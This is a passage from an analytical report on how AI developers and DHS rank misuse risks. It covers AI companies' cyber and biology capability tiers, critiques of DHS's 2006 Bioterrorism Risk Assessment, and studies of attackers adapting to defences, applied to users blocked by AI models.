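| Amazon | Critical | Moderate | "Material" help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their use |
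| Google | Critical | None given | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

These definitions date from 2025, and companies revise them. In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI suggested a high rating for a model that more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks, but it dropped that figure from the 2025 version.

The four definitions omit threat (T), which covers how many people are likely to attempt an attack and how many of them want to cause serious damage. They partly cover vulnerability (V), since they describe what an attacker could do with the model's help. They mostly express consequence (C) with an adjective. A few companies are more specific about consequences. Meta starts from outcomes, including widespread economic damage from automated scams, and xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.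 However, xAI had no cyber threshold at the time and relied on training its model to refuse harmful requests.

Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful" and "material", which two careful evaluators could apply differently to the same test results. They also object to the yes-or-no cut-off, which treats a model just below the threshold as safe and one just above it as dangerous, although the evidence about the two may be almost the same.

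Estimates of how much AI helps attackers also depend on what it is compared with. **Uplift** is the increase in an attacker's success or in total risk that AI causes, measured against a **baseline**, the estimated risk if attackers do not use that AI capability. Jackson and colleagues found that most frameworks compare a new model with AI systems that people can already use, rather than with what people could do without AI. Suppose each generation of models makes attackers 20% more successful than the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after five generations attackers succeed about two and a half times as often as they did at the start.

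### Whether "high" means the same in biology and cyber

The tier labels in the table do not match, even within cyber. Amazon's "critical" and Microsoft's "high" both describe a moderately skilled person who finds new software flaws with a model's help. The definitions have less in common across fields. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the high level for biology if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological threats, so the level depends on who gains an ability. The high level for cyber depends on how much work the model can automate and at what scale.

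Equal ratings need not mean equal risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is rated high in both cyber and biology. In cyber, it affects 5,000 attempted attacks a year and raises their success rate by two percentage points. If each extra success costs $1 million, the added loss is $100 million a year. In biology, it raises an attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack costs $1 trillion. If someone makes an attempt once a decade, the added loss is $1 billion a year, ten times the cyber loss. If someone tries once in a thousand years, it is $10 million a year, a tenth of the cyber loss. Which risk is larger depends on T, here the frequency of biological attempts, which the tiers omit.

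A company could make two levels comparable by setting both at the same expected loss. But it would need a numerical risk model of the kind Jackson and colleagues recommend, which includes estimates of attackers and harm as well as test results.

### Why organisations keep using tiers

A developer can test a new model and assign it a risk tier in the weeks before release, while an estimate of worldwide attempts at biological attack could take far longer and still be poor. The developer also has direct evidence about its own model but not about terrorists' intentions. Leaving out T, the likelihood of an attack, is defensible for the same reason as strengthening buildings without predicting earthquakes.

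Measurable thresholds can also be easier to audit. An outside evaluator can rerun a test and check whether the model passed, if the company fixed the test and the pass mark in advance. Magic, an AI developer, comes closer to this than most companies, with thresholds such as a tenfold fall in the cost of finding previously unknown software flaws. Terms like "meaningful uplift" give an auditor much less to check.

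The strongest argument for risk tiers is that they can commit a company to act. Frameworks link thresholds to measures such as restricting who can use a model, protecting its files from theft or monitoring its users. A probability of 0.3% has no such effect until someone decides what to do about it. Simple scores can also make an organisation look at its risks methodically, and the Port Authority's staff valued TRAM for that. In one project they worked with DHS to choose protection against a bomb, though that decision owed less to the scores than to a simulation showing that the blast could do more damage than their engineers had expected.

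DHS's programme for chemical plants shows that tiers are useful for screening. More than 29,000 sites held enough dangerous chemicals to qualify for a first questionnaire. DHS used the answers to narrow these to about 6,400, sorted them into four preliminary tiers, and required each site to prepare a security plan. The National Research Council found that the tiers rested almost entirely on possible casualties, and it could not establish how threat or vulnerability affected them. That may have been good enough for quickly excluding some 22,000 sites. But DHS had only 20 inspectors for the remaining 6,400, and the tiers gave them no way to decide which plant within a tier to visit first. An AI company whose model reaches "high" in both biology and cyber has the same difficulty deciding where its safety staff should start.

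## Attack probabilities supplied by experts: the 2006 bioterrorism assessment

AI companies' tiers leave out threat (T), the probability that someone attempts an attack. DHS tried to estimate this probability in its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA). A 2004 order, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, required the department to assess biological threats every two years. According to the National Research Council's *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* (2008), these assessments were intended to help the government find gaps in the country's biodefences and adjust its spending on them.

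DHS completed the first assessment in 2006 and classified it. A National Research Council committee spent much of the next year reviewing the method and published its findings in 2008, two years before the Council's broader review of risk analysis at DHS. The department considered most of the committee's conclusions sound, but disputed its overall verdict and the main criticisms behind it. Much of what outsiders know about the BTRA comes from this dispute.

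### How the model ranked 28 agents

The 2006 assessment covered 28 biological agents, including anthrax. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) explains that the officials who would use the results had asked for groups of agents ranked by risk. DHS therefore compared agents rather than targets or terrorist groups.

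The assessment's event tree had 17 stages. The first was how often each of four kinds of attacker (international groups, state-sponsored groups, domestic groups, and individuals or small cells) would start work on an attack. The attackers then chose among eight types of target and 28 agents. Later stages covered obtaining, preparing and transporting the agent, and included four points at which the authorities might stop the attackers. The final stage was whether anyone noticed the release. According to briefing slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the committee, the tree for anthrax alone had more than 35 million paths, about 2.2 million of which ended in an attack that nobody had stopped.

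Experts supplied a probability for every branch of the tree, including the branches where attackers make a choice. They gave each branch an expected value and a range, so a branch might have a 20% chance, with anything from 10% to 30% being plausible. DHS turned these estimates into a distribution of possible probabilities for each branch. A computer then drew one value for every branch, worked through the whole tree, and repeated this 500 times.

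The choice of agent strongly influenced the ranking. Intelligence specialists ranked the agents roughly by how likely terrorists were to pick them, mainly on the basis of familiarity. Battelle, the contractor that ran the model, rated the agents on ease of acquisition, lethality and stability. The model raised the specialists' figure to the power 0.6 and Battelle's to the power 0.4, then multiplied the two. Multiplying each figure by a percentage weight would not have changed the order of the agents, as the grant formula showed, but exponents can. Suppose the specialists consider agent A four times as likely a choice as agent B, while B scores eight times as high on its characteristics. Four to the power 0.6 and eight to the power 0.4 are both about 2.3, so the agents tie. If both exponents were 0.5, B would rank higher.

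Washburn (2008), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an outside assessment written for the committee, asked how experts who already knew each agent's lethality should treat this adjustment. If they had allowed for lethality in their answers, the formula would count it again, and they might shade those answers to compensate. The request to experts for an "input regarding known preferences of terrorists" was also vague, since one expert could read it as a probability and another as something looser. The model gave attackers an 80% chance of choosing one of just three agents.

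A separate consequence model estimated how many people an attack would expose, how many would fall ill and how many would die despite treatment. DHS calculated an agent's risk by multiplying the probability of each path by its harm and adding up the results. Given that attackers used a particular agent, a typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands or more, so it added only a few millionths of a death to the total.

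The main chart had a vertical line for each agent, with a dot for the average and marks for the 5th and 95th percentiles. DHS had **normalised** the figures, dividing them all by the total for the 28 agents so that the averages added up to 1. The chart therefore showed each agent's share of the risk but not how many deaths to expect.

### Errors that DHS could repair

The most obvious mistake was in the formula for repeated attacks. Suppose a first attack has succeeded, each further attempt succeeds with probability p, and the first failure ends the series. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1 + p + p² + p³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). The 2006 report instead used 1 + p/(1 + p)². The committee objected, and DHS's contractor responded with 1 + p/(1 − p)², which is also wrong.

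| Chance that each further attack succeeds | 2006 formula | Replacement formula | Correct number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 91 | 10 |

The 2006 formula for the number of attacks in a series is wrong, because it gives 1.25 even when every further attack is certain to succeed and the series would never end.

In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) acknowledged this mistake but no others. It said the error had changed the absolute risk by a factor of two but had not affected the published results, because the multiplier cancelled when DHS divided by the total. That is true if the multiplier is the same for every agent. But in the 2006 tree, the chance of repeated attacks depended on the type of group, groups differed in their choice of targets, and the choice of agent depended on the target. The error may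 therefore not have cancelled exactly, though it is unlikely to have changed the ranking much.

The committee would have dropped repeated attacks from the model. After one detected attack, governments and terrorists would both behave differently, as they did after September 2001, and DHS would have to estimate most of its probabilities again anyway.

Its complaint about the elicited distributions was that they made no difference to the average result. If experts think that the authorities stop an attack at some stage with a probability of either 10% or 30%, and consider both equally likely, the chance that the authorities stop the next attack is 20%. An expert who simply said 20% would have given the same answer. In general, if ξᵢ is the uncertain probability of outcome i, and fᵢ(x) is the probability of harm x given that outcome, then

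overall probability of harm x = Σ E(ξᵢ) × fᵢ(x)

Only the expected value E(ξᵢ) appears in the result, so DHS could have skipped the distributions and the 500 trees.

Washburn noted that this extends to a whole tree only if the uncertain probabilities at different stages are independent, as they were in the BTRA. It would fail if one unknown affected several stages. Suppose attackers must get through five stages, and their chance of success at each is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. But if the chances are all 10% or all 30%, depending on some unknown fact about the group, the chance of getting through all five stages is about 1 in 820, nearly four times higher. So the committee was right about the BTRA as DHS had built it, but the simplification could fail for AI misuse, where one model of uncertain ability may help an attacker at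 several stages.

DHS argued that the distributions showed officials how uncertain the estimates were, and that without them officials would have taken a ranking from 1 to 28 as sound. This is a good reason to report uncertainty, but the ranges in the chart were too narrow. According to Washburn, they reflected only the experts' doubts about the probabilities and left out the role of chance in how any one attack turns out. This omission matters most for infectious diseases, because one outbreak can die out while another spreads widely.

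The committee also thought the disease model was too detailed. It was an SEIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people and calculates how quickly they move from one group to the next. The National Research Council's *Summary* of the 2008 findings says that the existing data did not support this level of detail for any pathogen on the list. In its draft, the committee gave smallpox as a warning example. Past epidemics were well recorded, but leading modellers still disagreed for years about how to respond to an outbreak. They eventually traced the disagreement to different assumptions about how fast health services would react and whether patients infect others before or after symptoms appear.

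DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. It said the 2006 assessment had used SEIR models only for the six contagious agents, with parameters drawn from more than 2,800 articles. The briefing that the committee criticised was about plans for 2008. The department also found that passages in the draft closely followed an email from Marc Lipsitch of Harvard, who had heard most of that briefing and none of the others. If DHS was right, this criticism largely does not apply to the 2006 assessment. It still applies to the next edition, for which the department was considering SEIR models for every agent.

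Normalisation did more damage to the results than the faulty formula. The committee imagined that the United States developed cheap detectors, taught people to take shelter when an alarm sounded, and imposed quarantines quickly enough to cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. The normalised figures would not change. If the improvements are uneven, an agent's share of the risk can rise even though the agent is no more dangerous than before. Suppose agent A causes 60 expected deaths a year and agent B causes 40. If a vaccine cuts A's figure to 10, B's share doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

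The committee complained that it could not reproduce or check any result, because DHS had not disclosed the number it divided by to normalise the risks. DHS answered that its report explained the procedure, which it did, but without giving the number. DHS also said that the results had satisfied the White House official who received them, that senior officials wanted relative risks, and that undoing the normalisation would take the "push of a button". A government can use each agent's share of the total risk to decide which agent to study first, but not to judge whether biodefence deserves money that could go to flood protection, or whether last year's spending made anyone safer.

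### From a ranking of agents to a choice of defences

The committee listed five elements of risk analysis: formulating the problem, assessing the risk, understanding how people perceive it, communicating it and managing it. It found that the BTRA report used only the first two. This was a serious gap, because under the presidential directive the assessment was meant to help guide investment.

Ranking by agent can lead to the wrong investment, because many defences, such as faster quarantine, work against several diseases at once. Suppose that ten contagious agents each account for 3% of the total risk, while a single non-contagious agent accounts for 12%. A vaccine that eliminated the top agent's risk would cut the total by 12%. Quarantine measures that halved the risk from all ten contagious agents would cut it by 15%, but someone looking only at the top of the chart would not think of them.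 Washburn feared this mistake because most of the contagious diseases ranked low individually.

DHS's 2006 assessment included extra runs that varied the chance of stopping an attack and the effectiveness of medical treatment, and it compared agents by how many lives better countermeasures might save. But the committee said the model was slow to use for new questions and had to be run by its creators. The committee wanted a tool that officials could use to test a proposed defence quickly. DHS disagreed about the speed, at least for the event tree, which it said took minutes to solve. The consequence calculations took most of the time.

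### Whether an attacker's choice can be an input

These problems all have fairly conventional remedies, but the committee's objection to how the BTRA represented terrorists does not. Experts disagreed about whether that representation was an error at all.

The BTRA assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices of target and agent, much as a reactor model might assign a fixed probability to a valve failure. The committee pointed out that if scientists discovered an agent was far more or less effective than people had thought, the model's estimate of harm would change, but the probability of terrorists choosing that agent would not. It concluded that the analysis should calculate the probability of each choice from the attacker's aims and options. To supply that probability directly, an expert would have to think through the attacker's entire decision, and the committee saw no evidence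 that anyone had done this.

DHS said that its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' objectives and the likely consequences when they gave their estimates. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had made the same point at a meeting in February 2007, saying that an analyst could well account for the attacker's reasoning in a single probability. The committee proposed three models of attackers who pursue their own objectives. DHS objected that two of them assumed terrorists would know which choices did the most harm, which even the US government could not always predict after a decade of sophisticated modelling. Analysts would need to know what terrorists believed about the consequences, which is harder to find out than what terrorists do.

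There is some historical support for DHS here. *International Discussion of Bioterrorism Risk*, a symposium report from Sandia National Laboratories (2008), describes how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members and a scientist with a master's degree in genetic engineering, tried and failed to carry out biological attacks in the early 1990s. At one point it released a vaccine strain of anthrax over Tokyo. A model of an attacker who always picks the most harmful option would not have predicted that. The committee acknowledged that its approach would give a "conservative" estimate, meaning one that tends to overstate risk. That is acceptable when planning for the worst, but it can distort a ranking if the risk from some agents is overstated more than the risk from others.

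Ezell and von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts, set out a middle position in a note that DHS commissioned and published with its reply. They suggested that experts estimate attack probabilities under current defences and re-estimate them whenever the defences change. They argued that all probabilities depend on current knowledge and that terrorism is no different in principle. They also thought experts could compare the probabilities of attacks more easily than give absolute figures. For example, many experts would agree that a terrorist group is more likely to attack with radiological material than with a nuclear device, even if they could not put a probability on either.

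The two also polled seven prominent risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees were useful for terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using them alone and wanted to supplement them with other methods, not replace them. The poll is weaker support for the BTRA than it may seem, because the seven were not necessarily familiar with the BTRA and answered a question about event trees in general. Their answers also don't conflict much with the committee's final position. The committee's draft had called the BTRA's approach "the wrong framework" for such risks, but its final recommendation was that DHS explore models of intelligent adversaries "in addition to using event trees", which all seven could probably have accepted.

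In theory, DHS could answer the committee's objection by re-estimating the probabilities. An expert's estimate of how attackers are likely to behave today can help rank today's threats. But to compare twenty possible defences, DHS would have to ask its experts how terrorists would respond to each one. The 2006 tree needed at least 5,448 separate probabilities for each agent, and nobody could realistically repeat that for every proposal, even before considering what attackers might learn by watching the defences.

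The committee concluded that the BTRA "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until DHS had corrected its faults. DHS found this hard to reconcile with the committee's interim report, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had changed its mind after reading the full 2006 assessment. DHS replied that it had sent copies to the chairman and another key member in October 2006, before the interim report came out. It also argued that the committee had known since its first meeting about several of the issues it criticized in the final report, including the one about attackers' choices.

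DHS had a point about the timing, but a committee may reasonably become more critical as it learns more, and a mild interim report does not make the later arguments wrong. The department also argued that a simpler scoring analysis in the same 2006 report had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two methods used different evidence, since models that start from the same opinions about terrorists will tend to agree. Despite the faults that the review listed, Washburn called the assessment "a remarkable accomplishment" given the size of the task and the time available.

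### What became of the assessment

The 2008 edition was larger, although the committee had advised DHS to use less detail. It covered 38 human and five livestock pathogens, according to Sandia National Laboratories, and added indirect economic losses. DHS corrected the formula for repeated attacks and revised the normalisation, which still hid the absolute numbers. It continued to take attack probabilities from experts, who now came mainly from the intelligence agencies.

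Few other governments worked this way. At the symposium, which DHS sponsored in May 2008, officials and scientists from eight countries compared their methods. Most relied on scores for several criteria, and only a few discussed probabilistic risk assessment. Participants were generally more comfortable estimating the consequences of an attack than its likelihood. Many called likelihood the hardest part, and Australia's representative described threat as a "black box".

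In 2007, a second presidential directive required DHS to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. By 2011 this combined assessment drew on separate biological, chemical and radiological-nuclear models, and it supplied estimates of yearly frequencies, deaths and economic losses to a wider comparison of national risks. A DHS working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) describes these estimates, which remain classified, and shows that the department could produce absolute figures when it needed them. The likelihood estimates still relied heavily on intelligence analysts and other experts.

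The 2011 comparison had no figures for losses from cyberattacks because experts could estimate how often attacks would happen but could not agree on how much harm they would do. An organisation that ranks AI misuse may find that T is its least reliable estimate for biological threats, while C, the harm from a successful attack, is its least reliable for cyber threats.

DHS also had to get other agencies involved. In 2006 it consulted them ad hoc, and the health department, which would have to treat the victims, said it saw the assessment only after DHS had drafted it. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) found that DHS had since set up a working group for each assessment, which met every one to three months, and another for intelligence experts, which met as needed. But DHS had no written procedures for developing the assessments with other agencies, so cooperation depended on personal relationships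 between officials.

Despite their cost, the assessments had limited influence on decisions. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reports that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004. DHS had used them directly for two of its 12 response plans. Officials said that it had used them as background for another seven, but could not document how. It had not used them for the remaining three, and for two of those the officials did not know that the assessments existed. GAO also examined seven detection and response capabilities, and DHS had used the results directly for one of them, a network of air monitors called BioWatch. It had checked that BioWatch could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk.

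GAO recommended written guidance on when to use the assessments, and DHS agreed. In April 2016 officials told GAO they had put the guidance on hold indefinitely while they developed tools to make the assessments more useful for decisions. They had identified 102 DHS programmes that could affect the risk of such attacks, and were trying to estimate how much each could reduce it. That work was in its early stages, twelve years after the president had asked for an assessment to guide investment.

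## Attackers who respond to the defence

To work out how much each of its 102 programmes reduced risk, DHS needed to know how attackers would react to them. Ezell's group and Brown and Cox disagreed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010 and 2011, mainly about whether experts' attack probabilities could support that kind of decision.

### Whose knowledge the probability reflects

Ezell and von Winterfeldt had said in their note for DHS that every probability depends on current knowledge. Ezell and colleagues started from the same point and therefore saw "no fundamental difference" between judging the probability of an attack and that of a flood or a mechanical fault, according to Brown and Cox, who quote the passage. If they were right, experts could estimate the probability of an attack, and expected harm would be a useful first measure of terrorism risk.

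Brown and Cox granted that this reasoning seems impeccable for a single decision-maker. But terrorism involves a second decision-maker, the attacker, who often knows things that the defender doesn't and can find out more before acting. Attackers may even know how the defender has ranked the threats. A probability that fairly summarises the defender's knowledge can therefore be a poor guide to what the attacker will do.

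Ezell replied, much as DHS had to its reviewers, that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox responded that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. A defender can't know what an attacker has discovered, but can list what the attacker might discover and average over the possibilities. The result is a probability that depends on the defender's knowledge, as Ezell's side said. Brown and Cox do this in their main example. They objected to experts giving a single number without working through what the attacker may learn, and wrote that expert judgement was not in itself the problem. They also thought that defenders sometimes have no basis for averaging, and the two sides do disagree about that.

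### Rankings that attackers can read

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the list. The attacker skips the top two because the defender may be ready for them, skips the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to work, and chooses the third. Brown and Cox call such a ranking self-defeating, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening. If the experts move the third attack to first place, the attacker switches to whichever is now in the middle, so no ranking of the five can be right.

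A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. If an attacker has little idea what would succeed and trusts the defender's analysts, the attacker will attempt whatever the analysts consider most likely to succeed once the defences are in place. The attack at the top of the list would then happen even if the list were in random order, so the analysts could build up a perfect record of predictions without knowing anything about terrorism.

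Both examples depend on the attacker seeing the ranking and following a simple rule, and Brown and Cox don't estimate how often that happens. DHS classified the BTRA, which makes an attacker less likely to see its ranking. But even when a ranking is secret, an attacker can look at where the defender has spent the most on protection and infer what the defender values most.

### Two plans and one budget

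Brown and Cox's main example works even if the ranking stays secret. An attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides know that A has a 0.3 chance of succeeding and B a 0.6 chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. A and B could be attacks on two port cities, with the defender spending money on early warning and damage control.

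In this example, the attacker wants only to succeed and doesn't care how many people die. The preparations reduce the harm but not the chance of success, so they give the attacker no reason to go elsewhere. Because there is no displacement, the difficulty comes entirely from what the attacker can learn.

An analyst using the conventional method predicts that the attacker will choose B, because B is more likely to succeed, and advises the defender to prepare for B alone. That would save an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, compared with 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 from preparing lightly for both.

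Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, but cannot do the same for A. There is a 0.6 chance that the answer is yes, in which case the attacker carries out B and succeeds. There is a 0.4 chance that the answer is no, and then the attacker tries A, which works three times in ten. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

Preparing for B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Preparing for both: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

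The attacker can do some research, which raises the probability that they try A from 0 to 0.4. So preparing for both is now better, even though the defender's estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans and chooses A if both would work. This attacker chooses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the remaining 28% of cases, neither plan would work and the attacker does nothing. The table gives their attack probabilities and the expected deaths that follow from them.

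| What the attacker can learn first | Chance of A | Chance of B | Deaths if defender prepares for A | Deaths if defender prepares for B | Deaths if defender prepares for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Attempted attacks are least likely when the attacker can research both plans, because only then might there be no attack at all. Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is also lowest then, but expected deaths can be higher. If the defender made no preparations, an attacker who could research both plans would kill 720,000 people on average, compared with 600,000 for one who could learn nothing, because the better-informed attacker would attack less often but never fail.

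The advantage of preparing for both also depends on light preparation being almost as good as heavy preparation. When the attacker can research only B, preparing for both saves less than 7% more lives than preparing for B alone. If light preparation left 300,000 deaths instead of 200,000, preparing for both would save only 504,000 lives, and the defender should go back to preparing for B alone.

### Choosing a defence without knowing the odds

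A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out can't tell which row of the table applies, because all three pairs of attack probabilities are consistent with what the defender knows. Brown and Cox call such a collection an **uncertainty set**. They recommend a **robust choice**, which is the defence whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. In the table, the worst expected loss is 612,000 deaths if the defender prepares for A, 342,000 for B and 144,000 for both, so the robust choice is to prepare for both.

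This protects the defender against a bad surprise. But if the attacker can't learn anything useful, preparing for both leaves twice as many expected deaths as preparing for B alone.

A defender with some idea of the attacker's abilities can do better by using it. Suppose the attacker either can learn nothing or can learn whether B will work. Preparing for both is then better only if the probability that the attacker can learn this is above 62.5%. A defender who put that probability at 5% would expect 66,000 deaths after preparing for B and about 121,000 after preparing for both. Ezell's side could fairly point out that this is an ordinary calculation with conditional probabilities.

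The robust choice also depends on which possibilities analysts include in the set. One far-fetched possibility can determine the choice if its consequences are bad enough, and the choice may be useless if analysts leave out something the attacker can do.

Brown and Cox acknowledge that the simple analysis is sometimes right. Suppose research can only move B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25. B is more likely to succeed than A whatever the attacker learns, so the attacker always chooses B and the defender should prepare for B alone. The research is useless to the attacker because it can't change the decision, and studying it further wouldn't help the defender either. Before building a more elaborate model, analysts can check whether the attacker could plausibly learn something that would reverse the order of the options.

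### When past success rates mislead

The problem remains even with good records of past attacks. In another invented example, Brown and Cox divide attackers into elite and ordinary members of a group. The defender has only the totals in the bottom row.

| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
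| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier than A for both kinds of attacker, but it looks harder in the totals because ordinary members made nearly all the attempts at it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A defender who goes by the totals strengthens the defences against A, expecting any attackers who switch to B to fail most of the time. If everyone switched to B and each kind of attacker's success rate there stayed the same, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to about 49%.

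The success rates might not stay the same, though. The elite figure for B comes from only 11 attacks, and elite members who normally preferred A may have tried B only when it was unusually easy. A defender with the full table would therefore be unsure what displacement would do, but would avoid the confident, wrong prediction they would make from the totals alone.

### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

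Much of the evidence on how often attackers switch comes from airports. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a statistical model that related each kind of attack to recent levels of the others, and tested whether the counts shifted when a new policy began. After screening began, hijackings fell, while assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-taking increased.

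Before 1973 there were just over 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. An earlier analysis by Enders and colleagues estimated the fall in hijackings at almost 11 a quarter.

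Threats and diplomatic incidents also fell, so the difference between 14 and 19 does not mean that the detectors caused five extra attacks a quarter. Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one and that the total did not change, according to Bocchino's University of Alabama article, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention measures, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, who pooled five studies of airport screening. On average, hijackings fell by about six per period and other attacks rose by 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant, but the combined change was not. That fits attackers switching entirely from hijackings to other attacks, but it doesn't rule out a moderate net rise or fall in attacks. The five studies also aren't independent, because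 four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988 that covered much of the same history. A before-and-after comparison also can't easily separate the effect of screening from that of anything else that changed early in 1973.

Attacks on embassies followed a similar pattern. After the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the compounds increased, and Sandler considered these more harmful to society than the attacks the fortifications prevented.

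Counting attacks therefore isn't enough to judge a defence. Suppose each attack it prevents would have done harm H, and a share d of those attacks reappear elsewhere, each doing harm h. The defence reduces total harm only if H is greater than d × h. If every prevented attack reappears, d is 1, and the defence helps only if the new attacks do less harm than the old ones would have. Such a defence may still be worth paying for, as Sandler says, if it diverts attackers from the targets where they could kill the most people.

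Attackers can also keep the same target and change their equipment. Some hijackers replaced metal guns with plastic ones, and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, which metal detectors could not pick up. Attackers can also change their timing. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorists brought forward planned attacks, and within months terrorism returned to its old level. Sandler warns that a lull after such a burst of attacks can look like success when the attackers are only replacing the resources they have used up.

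### When displacement is only partial

Enders and Sandler later tested whether tighter security in rich countries after September 2001 had pushed attacks into poor ones. Their 2005 paper, *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, used records of more than 12,000 incidents from 1968 to 2003. They expected such a shift but found it only in attacks that caused American casualties. They found clearer evidence that attacks had moved from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially attacks on US targets.

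Some of that movement may not be displacement, since the invasion of Afghanistan gave terrorists new grievances, and the data end little more than two years after the attacks. Enders and Sandler also explain that attackers who value a target highly enough will still attack it despite the added difficulty.

*The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, a study of the West Bank barrier by Perry, Apel and colleagues, found even less displacement. Israel began building the barrier in 2002 to keep out suicide bombers, and completed different sections at different times. The study compared the timing and location of attacks and deaths with the progress of construction. It found that the barrier and the security operations around it prevented suicide bombings and other attacks "with little if any apparent displacement", according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security Effectiveness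 of the Israeli West Bank Barrier* (2016). The finding covers the barrier and the operations together, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of the barrier alone.

Research on ordinary crime has found similar results. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a review by Guerette and Bowers of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Evaluators found displacement in 26% of the instances where they looked for it. In 27% they found **diffusion of benefits**, a fall in crimes the project had not targeted. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in the targeted crime.

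A terrorist group with a political aim is probably more persistent than a shoplifter, so these percentages may be too optimistic for terrorism. But analysts have no good reason to assume that every attacker will move, or that none will. The share who move probably depends on how much money and effort the alternative takes and how well it serves the attacker's purpose.

### Blocked users, published rankings and cheaper research

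Applying this to AI misuse requires inference, because the evidence comes from aircraft, embassies, walls and ordinary crime. The most obvious difference is how easily attackers can switch. Hijackers who turned to kidnapping had to plan a new kind of operation, while someone refused by one AI model can try another company's model within minutes. Displacement between models is therefore likely to be high wherever several are about equally useful. If only one model is good enough for the task, a refusal leaves the user with a worse tool or none.

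Suppose an AI company blocks 1,000 users who each attempt one fraud, and 5% of them would have succeeded. The block prevents 50 frauds on the company's model. If 700 of those users move to a rival's model and 4% succeed there, they commit 28 frauds, so the true reduction is 22. The company may still report 50, because its records don't show the frauds committed with the rival's model.

Blocked users may also switch methods. A fraudster who can't get help with one kind of scam will probably try another, since any of them makes money. Someone set on a biological attack is less likely to turn to fraud. Such switching may therefore matter more for a ranking that lists many kinds of fraud separately than for one that compares fraud as a whole with biological attack.

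AI companies publish some of their rankings, including the tiers their models have reached. Skilled hackers probably learn little from an announcement that a model is rated high for cyberattack, since they could discover most of it by using the model. But a novice who doesn't know what AI can do might treat the announcement as a recommendation, like the attacker who trusts the defender's list. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's work, and Brown and Cox note that credible information about countermeasures may deter attackers. Companies could get much of both benefits by publishing their general ratings without revealing which safeguards fail most often.

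AI could also make an attacker's research easier, and tests of a model's abilities could easily miss this. In the two-plan example, an attacker who learns nothing succeeds 60% of the time, while one who can find out whether B will work succeeds 72% of the time, although neither plan has become easier to carry out. An evaluator who tested an AI model's help with A and B separately would find no uplift, yet expected deaths would rise by a fifth if the defender had made no preparations. The effect is probably stronger for fraud and cyberattack, where attackers can try many approaches with little effort, than for biology, where finding out what works usually takes laboratory skill and time.

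A team ranking AI misuse threats could borrow the idea of an uncertainty set without adopting the robust rule. It would calculate the ranking several times, under different assumptions about what attackers can learn and how many blocked users go elsewhere. A threat that stays near the top each time is a sound priority even if nobody knows which assumption is right. If the order changes, the team learns which facts about attackers it most needs to investigate.

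## Deriving attack probabilities from the attacker's choice

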